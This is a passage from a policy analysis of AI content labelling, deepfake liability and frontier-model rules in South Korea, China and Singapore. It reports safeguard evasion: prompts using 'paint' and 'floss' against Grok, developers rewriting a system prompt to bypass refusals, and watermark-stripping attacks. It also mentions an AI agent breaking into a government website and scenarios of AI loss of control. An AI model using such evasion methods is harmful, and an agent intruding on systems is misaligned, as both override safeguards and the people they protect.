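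RedNote, one of the more active platforms, announced in February that it would label undeclared AI posts itself and restrict their reach, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). From January to April it dealt with over a million cases of AI misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. Qian attributes this enforcement partly to business interests, since RedNote depends on users believing that they are talking to other people. Platforms whose revenue depends more on traffic than on users' trust may have less reason to look for undeclared AI content.

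Researchers could run a better audit cheaply by generating 1,000 videos with popular Chinese tools, uploading some untouched and some as screen recordings, and counting how many appear with a notice. They should also upload genuine videos to see how many the platforms wrongly label. The standard sets a minimum height for the letters in a notice but no minimum share of AI content that platforms must catch, so the CAC has no published target for judging the results.

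### How labels get lost

Metadata is easy to lose, even by accident. A screenshot creates a new file without the label. Converting a file, exporting it from editing software or reposting it on another platform can also strip the metadata. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre in Gansu, told Xinhua that content one platform would label may pass unnoticed on another after a simple change of format.

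Watermarks in the picture itself are harder to remove, but strong JPEG compression can weaken or destroy them. So can a "regeneration attack", in which someone runs the picture through another AI model that redraws it almost identically without the hidden pattern. Compulsory watermarks would therefore help more against ordinary reposting than against someone determined to hide where an image came from.

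People who lack the skill to remove labels can buy tools or services that do it. Xinhua's reporters found basic tools for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and customised services that cost thousands. The CAC's February action removed some of these products from Taobao and other shopping sites, but Qian's review, nearly ten months after the rules began, still describes paid services on Taobao and free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some AI companies also offer watermark removers that can erase the companies' own labels.

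When the label is gone, platforms need software that recognises AI content from the picture alone. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on entirely AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had changed part of a real photograph. This is a serious weakness in detecting deepfakes, since nudifying programs change only part of a photograph. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from models that were not covered in their training data.

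Even a good detector would make many mistakes at this scale. RedNote receives over 9 million posts a day. Suppose that 5% of them are AI-generated, and that the detector catches 91% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would correctly flag about 410,000 posts and wrongly flag about 428,000, so more than half of its labels would be wrong.

RedNote and Weibo users already complain that platforms have flagged text they wrote themselves as AI-generated, and some digital artists livestream their drawing to prove they did the work. A platform can reduce such errors by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more AI content. Wrongly flagged creators also have a reason to learn how to avoid detection, and people who want to hide their use of AI can use the same methods.

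### Whether labels change what people believe

Xinhua cites a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University that found users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. Xinhua doesn't explain how the team measured scepticism or whom it asked. The rise would also be good news only if people had become more sceptical of fakes in particular, because the rules might have left them less well informed if they had also started to doubt real footage, such as that of a flood.

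Researchers with suitable survey data could test whether labels help by comparing how well people distinguished real videos from fake ones shortly before and after the rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Comparing apps that introduced labels that day with slower apps would be even better, because publicity about the new rules could have made everyone more suspicious.

Experiments elsewhere suggest that AI labels make people more sceptical of true and false content alike. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

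Any law that labels content by how it was made will make an AI-generated diagram in an accurate flood warning somewhat less credible, but will have no effect on the credibility of a lie that a person typed without AI. Labels that identify false claims would be more useful to readers, but somebody would have to decide what is false, and Singapore's POFMA is controversial because it grants that power.

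A label may also fail to undo the effect of a vivid video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were specifically warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. That warning was much more noticeable than a small text label shown for two seconds in the corner of a phone screen.

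Labels could make some fakes more persuasive. If viewers come to expect a notice on every AI video, they may treat a video without one as genuine. The risk grows as honest users comply, because a larger share of the unlabelled fakes then comes from people who intend to deceive. A platform could reduce this risk by telling viewers that a missing label does not prove a video is genuine, though few people would probably remember this while scrolling.

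### Deception and humiliation

Labels are most useful when the harm depends on a false belief. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble spread widely. A clear label would have made the picture much less misleading, and people who shared it out of sympathy would have had no reason to remove the label. The same is true of Wang's Maybach and many of the fake fires in the CAC's February notice. Labels will do less to stop professional fraudsters, who can pay 9.9 yuan to have them removed.

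Other cases in the notice had little to do with deception. Children know that Ultraman is fictional, so an "AI-generated" label wouldn't make a disturbing cartoon any more suitable for them. If a greeting in a celebrity's cloned voice is labeled, the buyer knows that the celebrity didn't record it, but the seller is still profiting from the voice without permission.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of a harm that labels can't prevent. The people who request them on 4chan or trade them on Telegram already know they are fake. If a student sends a labelled deepfake nude of a classmate to a group chat, the others may believe the label and still laugh at her, save the picture and pass it on. South Korea's Article 14-2 deals with this harm better than labels do, since it applies whether or not the image is realistic.

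The hidden label could still help police find whoever made such an image, because it identifies the service and the item, and Chinese services must verify their users. The Xi'an team told Xinhua that tracing responsibility in one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news took 12 hours instead of the usual 72. But the label helps only if the maker used a service that follows the rules and left the metadata intact. No company adds a label when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

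## Liability of those who build the generator

A man who runs a colleague's photograph through a nudifying app commits a crime in South Korea. It is less clear whether the developers who charged him to use the app also commit one, since they can argue that he made the fake.

### Four grounds for liability

A court or regulator could hold a developer liable on any of four grounds:

- Intent: the developer wants the illegal output, usually because customers pay for it, and builds the product to supply it.
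- Knowledge: the developer doesn't aim at illegal output but learns that users are producing it and carries on.
- Failure to take reasonable precautions: the developer should have foreseen the misuse and left out safeguards that a careful company would have added.
- Strict liability: the developer is liable for the output, however careful it was.

Liability is hardest to prove when it requires intent and easiest when it is strict, but strict liability also applies to developers who did everything they could to prevent harm. The Korean and Singaporean entries below rest largely on general rules, because courts in neither country seem to have applied those rules to an AI developer.

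| Ground | South Korea | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A developer who deliberately helps a user commit a crime can be an accomplice | Same | Courts have jailed app developers |
| Knowledge | Probably only if it amounts to deliberate help | Platforms must act once a victim notifies them | Providers must act on illegal material they find |
| No reasonable precautions | Regulators can ask for safeguards | Codes bind large platforms, but guidelines for AI developers are voluntary | Providers must check prompts and output |
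| Strict liability | Privacy law may come close | No specific rule for AI developers | Rules on generative AI come close |

South Korea's privacy law could matter because it doesn't depend on who typed the prompt. According to Digital Watch's *Grok faces regulatory scrutiny in South Korea over explicit AI content*, a provider may be handling personal data unlawfully if its system makes a sexual image of an identifiable person without their consent.

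In China, Article 9 of the 2023 Interim Measures gives AI providers the responsibilities of a content producer, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site. Civil courts have also held a provider liable even when the user chose the subject. In a February 2024 case, users typed "Ultraman" into an AI platform and got pictures of the Japanese superhero. The Guangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had infringed the plaintiff's rights (Ma, Xu and Wu 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

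Singapore has been the most cautious. When a member of Parliament asked about compulsory content filters for high-risk AI tools, MDDI replied that testing standards were still developing and pointed to its guidelines and testing tools.

### Grok's "Edit Image" button

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that let users of X edit pictures posted by other people. The button took them to Grok's website, where they could change the picture and then download it or post it on X. Users could also ask the @Grok account in a public conversation to edit a picture, and the result appeared in that conversation.

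The best account of what followed is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law. X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had evaded the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies said they became aware of the problem on 28 December, the same day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

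The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million for about the same period. The commissioner took no position on the volume. Both estimates start the day after the companies say they knew about the problem, so by either estimate Grok produced well over a million such images after its developer knew.

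The misuse was also foreseeable. In *Opening Remarks by MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, Singapore's junior minister Rahayu Mahzam compared it to an incident in January 2024, when people used Microsoft Designer to make sexual images of Taylor Swift. She thought Grok was worse because it could publish the image as well as make it. In July 2025, xAI had given Grok a new model that better preserved a person's face when editing a photograph. A careful company would have tested how users could misuse that ability.

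X and xAI argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The commissioner's reasoning seems right, at least for a hosted service. A developer can be at fault even when the user is too, just as a garage that knowingly sends out a car with faulty brakes is still at fault if the driver was drunk.

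### What Asian authorities did about Grok

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, 2026). Its communications ministry had found no clear safeguards against making pornography from real photographs of Indonesians. Three weeks later, the ministry began to restore access after X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents (MLex, *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge*, 2026). The ministry said access was conditional and that it could reassess the decision at any time (VOI, *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*).

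Malaysia's block followed on 11 January. The country's communications regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator objected that this ignored risks arising from "the design and operation" of the tool, according to Bernama, the national news agency. In the terms used above, the regulator demanded reasonable precautions, while X offered to act once it had knowledge.

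On 13 January the regulator announced that it had appointed lawyers to sue (SoyaCincau's *MCMC to take legal action against X over Grok misuse* (2026)). It is unclear whether it sued. The regulator later lifted the block after X confirmed that the safeguards were in place, but said it would keep monitoring the service (Bernama, 2026). Malaysia had used blocking partly because it lacked other tools. Large social media platforms there need a licence, but X was exempt because it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users. Marketing-Interactive reports that the government was considering changing that threshold.

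On 14 January, South Korea's media regulator asked X for a plan to protect minors and warned that non-consensual sexual deepfakes are a crime (The Free Press Journal's *South Korea Asks Social Media Platform X To Safeguard Minors* (2026)). AJP's *Korea moves fast on Grok as global deepfake backlash grows* reports that the regulator also asked where Grok's training data came from, how its filters worked and who was accountable for the service in South Korea. The privacy regulator opened a preliminary review, which The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026) describes as a move towards regulatory action. South Korea did not block Grok, and neither regulator appears to have announced a penalty.

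Singapore's regulator, IMDA, said on 20 January that it was "engaging" X. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that nobody in Singapore had filed a police report about such images by January. In March the opposition politician He Ting Ru asked what the talks had achieved and whether X had been punished (He, 2026, *Speech by He Ting Ru On MDDI*). IMDA sent X a letter of caution on 31 March, but for its general failure to find child sexual abuse material. Koh (2026), in *TikTok, X warned by IMDA*, reports that cases on X linked to Singapore users rose from 33 in 2024 to 73 in 2025.

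X stopped the @Grok account from producing images of women and children in revealing clothing, according to MDDI. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, had found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from late December. On 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10%. The blocks and pressure from many other governments may both have contributed to the drop, and some users had probably lost interest.

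The fix was also partial. Later in January, the image features were still available on Grok's own app and website (The Star, *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy*, 2026). In June, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). That month, the Canadian commissioner concluded that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked.

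Indonesia and Malaysia therefore got promises from X quickly, but they seem to have relied mainly on those promises when they restored access. They could have asked X to let an outside tester try a few thousand prompts first, including "paint" and "floss". Blocking Grok also cuts off people who use it to write code or translate a letter.

US states are now suing to make Elon Musk's companies pay for sexualised images made with Grok. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, alleging that the companies had avoided safeguards when they designed Grok (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). The states come close to alleging intent when they argue that weak safeguards were "a feature", in the words of Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026). New Mexico sued on 1 December and is seeking $5,000 per violation plus the profits, according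 to 송 (2026), in *뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다*. xAI has itself sued one of its users over such images, as Mike Masnick of Techdirt reported in July.

### The Alien Chat case

On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court upheld the prison sentences of two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app. The case involved obscene text rather than deepfakes, but Chinese media call it the country's first conviction of AI service providers over pornographic output.

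The developers began work in May 2023 and launched the app in June. It ran on a language model from abroad that refused sexual requests. To get past the refusals, they rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. They also ranked the most popular characters and rewarded the users who created them. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) gives these details from the first judgment. The app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

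Police arrested the pair in April 2024 after a user complained. Examiners then took 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and judged 3,618 (29%) obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users. This suggests that sex was a large part of what people paid for, but the sample excluded the four-fifths of users who didn't pay.

In September 2025 a district court sentenced the main developer to four years and his co-defendant to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. At the first appeal hearing, in January 2026, the judges adjourned to get expert opinions on how the technology worked (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). After a second hearing in May, they kept both sentences but changed the conviction to "producing and disseminating".

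Officials had disagreed from the start about which crime the main developer had committed. The Beijing News' *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) reports that police investigated the app for illegal use of an information network but detained him for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing obscene material, disseminating it and illegally using an information network, but charged him only with disseminating it. The trial court convicted him of producing it.

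The distinction between producing and disseminating text affects who counts as its author. If the developers only disseminated the text, someone else must have produced it, most obviously the users who typed the prompts. If the developers produced it, a company could be the legal author of text it never saw. The appeal court's combined charge covers both possibilities. The court also seems to treat sending a reply to one paying user as dissemination, which would apply to almost any chatbot.

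A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang Province, gave a fuller explanation in a similar case that Xinhua reported in November 2026. A former programmer at a large games company and five partners had broken a model's safety limits and sold users sexual chats and pictures. The service generated over 370,000 still images, and examiners found more than 9,000 of the 12,500 sampled to be obscene. It earned only about $24,000. The six developers received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

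The developers argued that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the developers had built, so the developers had "substantial control" over the output and had directly caused it. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that "technological neutrality" was not a defence. She also said sentencing should take into account how easily AI inflates the number of images, and should distinguish private, on-demand output from material that spreads.

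Both convictions rest on intent, because the defendants deliberately removed safeguards to sell what those safeguards blocked. The convictions don't settle what would happen to a company that left its filters on but whose users got round them. Article 9 is broad enough to worry such a company, but a criminal court would have to go well beyond these two cases to jail its staff. Neither report mentions charges against the developers of the underlying models, which makes sense because they had built in the safeguards that the defendants removed.

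### Nudifying apps and add-ons for particular people

A nudifying app is an easier case than Grok because undressing people is its main purpose, so its developer can hardly claim not to have foreseen that use. On the Yuyao court's reasoning, a Chinese developer who sold such an app would be a producer of obscene material. In South Korea, prosecutors would probably have to treat the developer as an accomplice to a particular user's crime, which is difficult if they can't identify the user or the victim.

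Responsibility is harder to assign when someone adapts an open-weight model to depict a particular person. One company trains the base model, a hobbyist trains the add-on, a website hosts the file, and a stranger downloads it and makes the picture. The best public count is still Hawkins's from 2025, which covered almost 35,000 variants with an average of about 430 downloads each. It leaves out variants that people keep to themselves or trade in private chats, and it doesn't measure how many pictures each download led to or how many of those were sexual.

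The Yuyao test doesn't fit the hobbyist well, because the Yuyao developers ran a service and controlled what it could produce, while someone who uploads an add-on can't control what strangers do with it. Article 14-2 may not cover the hobbyist either, since training a model may not count as editing. Under Singapore's 2025 Act, the victim could report a fake nude made with the add-on, but probably not the add-on itself, since a file of weights isn't an image.

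Legislators could close this gap with a narrow offence of distributing a model adapted to make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. It would not affect the company that trained the base model or someone who trains an add-on on their own face. The law could also require the hosting website to remove such files once the victim reports them. Add-ons that reproduce an actress's face but aren't sexual in themselves would be the difficult cases. An offence limited to sexual add-ons would not cover them, even though a user can combine one with a pornographic model in minutes. A ban on all unauthorised likenesses would cover them, but it would also apply to political satire.

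### A few developers or many users

The strongest reason to put duties on developers is that there are so few of them. If the Alien Chat sample was typical, about 22,500 paying users had obscene chats on the app. Police stopped all of it by arresting two people. South Korean police needed a year to identify 1,438 deepfake suspects. Even if each of them had made 400 fakes, the total would be about 575,000, less than a fifth of what Grok is estimated to have produced in 11 days. (The estimate for Grok includes people in bikinis, so many of those images might not be crimes in South Korea.)

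Developers can also act before anyone gets hurt. A filter can block a student from generating a nude image of a classmate, while a prosecution starts after her friends have seen it. And a company is more likely than a 15-year-old to weigh the cost of a fine against the cost of a safeguard.

Holding a developer liable can stop misuse of an existing model only while the developer controls it. A court could fine a company for releasing an open-weight model like Stable Diffusion, which much of the 4chan trade in deepfakes relies on, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work. The threat of liability might persuade developers to remove sexual images from the training data of their next model, though users could train it further to restore some of what was missing.

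Small developers can also move abroad. The Yuyao group ran its service on a foreign platform, but police still caught all six members because they could reach the people themselves. A developer who lives in a country that ignores Chinese or Korean requests has much less to fear. Moving can still hurt the business, since an app that loses its place in app stores and its payment processor will reach fewer customers. X couldn't avoid regulators by moving, so it took the threat of losing Indonesian and Malaysian users seriously.

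The objection to broad liability is that it would discourage lawful uses. Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a day, 1% of them illegal, and its filter stops 99.9% of those. The service would still produce 100 illegal images a day. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for every one, and its safest response would be to refuse anything that resembles bare skin, including medical illustrations, swimwear advertisements and life drawing. A large company might absorb the cost, but a small one would probably remove the feature.

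A duty to take reasonable precautions avoids most of this problem, because a court could decide that 99.9% is good enough. It also suits hosted services like Grok better than a rule based on intent, which would require proof that xAI wanted the images. Intent is a better standard for people who release model files, since they can't supervise how the files are used. Strict liability seems hard to justify for either group.

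Someone would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and Singapore's reply about developing standards is fair on that point. Regulators can still ask a company for evidence before a standard is finished. The Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had generated, and xAI answered that it had no reliable way to count them on its standalone service. A company that offers image editing to millions of people should at least be able to sample its own output and report the result.

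## What the three states require of frontier models

Of the three states, only South Korea has binding safety duties written for frontier models, and it has not publicly applied them to any model. China has described the risks of such models in detail, but in guidance that carries no penalties. Its binding rules mostly serve other purposes, such as controlling content and exports. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and research.

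| State | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 32 (January 2026) | Binding, but fines are mostly suspended |
| South Korea | AI ethics principles (August 2026) | Guidance |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Guidance |
| China | Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Binding, but its AI article gives developers no duties |
| China | Export controls on 23 AI technologies (October 2026) | Draft, with a registration duty in the meantime |
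| Singapore | Framework for AI agents (January 2026) | Guidance |
| Singapore | Singapore Consensus (2025) | Research agenda |

### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act has three sets of rules, which apply under different conditions. The labelling duty depends on what a product generates. The rules on "high-impact AI" depend on where someone uses the system. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists areas such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans. Article 32, the only part of the Act aimed at frontier AI, depends mainly on the model itself.

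According to Kim Dong-won (김, 2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, the Act's enforcement decree applies Article 32 only to systems that meet all three of these conditions:

- the total compute used to train the system is at least 10^26 FLOP
- the system uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

The law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), and the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, give the same figure. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes it as 10^26 operations per second, which confuses a total number of operations with a speed. All the AI chips in the world could not reach that speed, so on that reading the law would never apply to anyone.

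The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the ministry took the number from a US national security memorandum. The threshold, 10^26, is ten times the European Union's. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10^26.

The other two conditions are much harder to apply. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis of compute thresholds, argues that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty for developers. South Korea has combined a clear compute threshold with qualitative conditions like these. A developer can add up its own compute, but whether its technology is among "the most advanced" depends on what its competitors have released. A model could stop meeting that condition within a year while remaining just as dangerous. The conditions are still useful because they let the ministry exclude a system that used enormous compute for something harmless,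 such as weather forecasting.

### A model just under the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens of text. For each token, the software performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. That gives the usual estimate:

Training compute = 6 × weights × tokens
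= 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13)
= 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is 4% below the Korean threshold, so Article 32 would not apply to it, regardless of its capabilities. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. Its compute would already be almost ten times the European threshold.

The estimate covers only the main training run. Developers then train the model further, for example by having it attempt problems many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The decree's reference to cumulative compute suggests that this later training counts. If it took 5% as much compute as the main run, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the others in a long document, which adds to the total.

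Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called "mixture of experts", and applying the formula to all their weights gives a figure that is much too high. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion weights at a time, its training would take about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. An outsider who knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate its compute tenfold.

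Even an exact count of training compute would miss some of what makes a model capable. A company can train a small model on answers from a much larger one, and the small model benefits from compute that may not appear in its own total. A model can also solve harder problems if its operator lets it reason for longer before answering, which uses compute after training. As training methods improve, the same 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model.

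The US think tank ITIF criticised compute thresholds as a blunt obligation in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and argued for oversight based on how systems perform. That would deal with most of these problems, but a regulator can test performance only once a model exists, while a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. The threshold therefore works better for choosing which models to examine closely than for measuring danger. South Korea's version is less useful for this because a model that exceeds the threshold must still meet two other conditions to be covered.

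### Whether any model is covered

When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The government had said the same in September 2025, when it expected such models to appear soon.

This is hard to reconcile with outside estimates of training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. The ministry may have doubted that estimate, since developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Or it may have decided that Grok 3 did not meet the other conditions, in which case those conditions exclude more models than the compute threshold does.

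The January statement is also old by the standards of this technology. By September 2026, the Korean press was describing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a model that some people consider the first artificial general intelligence (박, 2026). If Article 32 doesn't cover that model, its purpose is hard to see. The ministry doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the article covers GPT-6 Astra or any other model released since January. It could settle this by publishing a list of covered models with its reasons.

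### The duties and the fine

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a company with a covered system to find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's development and use. The company must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results of this work to the science minister. It doesn't need the minister's approval before releasing the model, so Article 32 is much lighter than China's review of chatbots, in which officials can delay a launch.

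Article 32 also sets no deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, whereas New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, gives companies 72 hours. Kim describes a case in which a deadline would matter. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and the government considered the information it received inadequate. If an agent did the same to a Korean ministry's website, Article 32 would require the agent's developer to have a response system, but would not itself set a deadline for telling the ministry.

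The law can reach foreign developers, which matters because most frontier models come from abroad. A company without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country if it meets any of these tests:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won ($662 million)
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million)
- it had an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

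The large US developers would probably qualify on revenue alone. A foreign company that has been fined for ignoring the ministry's orders must also appoint a representative. People who run open-weight models at home will rarely meet any of these tests.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,600), the same as for breaking the labelling duty. The ministry can impose it only on a company that has ignored an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine for watching a sexual deepfake is also the same, though a viewer can also go to prison. If a model cost $200 million to train, the maximum fine would be about a ten-thousandth of the training cost.

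Lee compares the Korean maximum with the European Union's highest AI fine, 35 million euros, which applies to prohibited uses of AI. A fairer comparison is the European maximum for developers of general-purpose models. That is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so it is at least about 800 times the Korean fine.

A small fine might still work if companies care about their reputations or expect the government to take stronger measures later. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters that the law passed because the country needed "a foundation to keep the discussion going", not because it was perfect. That is a reasonable case for starting small, but a company that disagreed with the ministry about a serious danger could pay the small fine and carry on.

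### The grace period and the budget

The ministry is not yet using even these limited powers. The grace period of at least a year that suspends labelling fines also covers Article 32, and the ministry will generally not investigate companies during that time. It makes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration. The grace period could end in January 2027, but officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions.

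Companies required to assess risks must still do so. Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer who advises companies on the Act, points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the government has suspended the sanctions but not the duties. There is no public record of an order or fine under Article 32.

So far, companies seem much more concerned about other parts of the Act. By September 2026, they had sent 461 online questions to the ministry's help desk. According to Jo Byeo-ri's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), 212 were about transparency, which includes labelling, and 117 were about whether a product counted as high-impact AI. That leaves 132 for everything else, including Article 32. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready for the Act. Few start-ups could afford a training run near 10^26 FLOP, so frontier safety was probably not what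 worried them.

The government has also put little money into checking frontier models. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports that the science ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won (about $22 million) on AI safety and trust. The two budgets needn't be equal, because computing infrastructure is expensive and safety research mostly needs money for salaries. But the ministry would need specialists to judge developers' risk assessments, and large AI companies can pay them far more.

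South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, is the most likely place for that expertise. It is building a national system for evaluating AI, as Jeong Hyeon-jeong (정, 2026) describes in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The ministry could compare the institute's test results with companies' own reports.

### Proposals to strengthen the Korean law

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) summarises the bills, two of which would matter for frontier AI.

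Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and his co-sponsors want the state to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could solve the problem of the model at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because officials could designate a dangerous model of any size. The proposal would also give officials much more discretion, and companies would want to know in advance what leads to designation. Publishing a list of dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, would make designations more predictable.

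A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and her co-sponsors would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The current Act does little to regulate AI agents. At an event in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised it for lacking procedures to assign responsibility and compensate victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, according to Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

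Any stronger rules will probably come as amendments. On 6 November the presidential AI strategy council decided that the government should revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, as Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The council made an exception for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, and plans separate laws for them.

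The government doesn't want these rules to slow Korean developers down. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that a leading country adjusting its pace is in a very different position from one that slows itself down while catching up. He wanted faster research and industrial use, but also brakes that work. Article 32 could be one of those brakes, but the ministry hasn't tested it yet.

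South Korea therefore started largely afresh when it turned to frontier models. Article 32 has a different trigger from the sexual crimes act and the election ban, puts duties on developers instead of users, and puts the science ministry in charge instead of the police or the content regulator. The labelling duty is the main part of the AI Basic Act that continues the country's deepfake policy. Lee argues that the Act would have done little for the victims of Grok's image editor, since it would only have required xAI to label the pictures.

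### China's guidance on weapons knowledge and loss of control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses frontier risks more explicitly than Article 32 does. The national standards committee TC260, which also wrote the content tests for chatbots, published the framework in September 2024. A revised version followed a year later.

The revised framework recommends that developers screen sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. Companies train general-purpose models on huge collections of text, some of which covers the basic science of these weapons. The framework warns that a model that can also search for and combine further information might help extremists or terrorists design and make them, and that existing weapons controls might then stop working.

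The framework also treats loss of control as a real possibility. It describes a future in which AI systems obtain outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with people for control. Among other measures, it recommends keeping humans in charge of important decisions and having a way to stop a system in an emergency. Many Western governments have avoided describing the risk so bluntly in official documents.

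The framework doesn't bind developers. It has no compute threshold or penalties, and it doesn't require companies to send officials the results of tests for weapons knowledge. A Chinese company could release an open-weight model that gave detailed help with making a nerve agent without breaching any duty in the framework, although the release might well break other laws.

China could make the guidance binding with tools it already has. TC260 could turn parts of the framework into a mandatory standard, as the authorities did with labels. Officials could also add questions about pathogens and cyberattacks to the tests a chatbot must pass before launch, which now focus on political content.

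Even with those questions added, a test before public launch would not cover models that companies use only internally, where some loss-of-control risks could arise first. A rule that applied from the start of training, as Article 32 does for covered systems, would address those risks better.

### China's cybersecurity law and draft export controls

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendments added the law's first article on AI, under which the state supports AI research, develops training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are all tasks for the government, so a developer can't breach the article. Its main practical effect may be to give regulators a legal basis for more detailed rules later.

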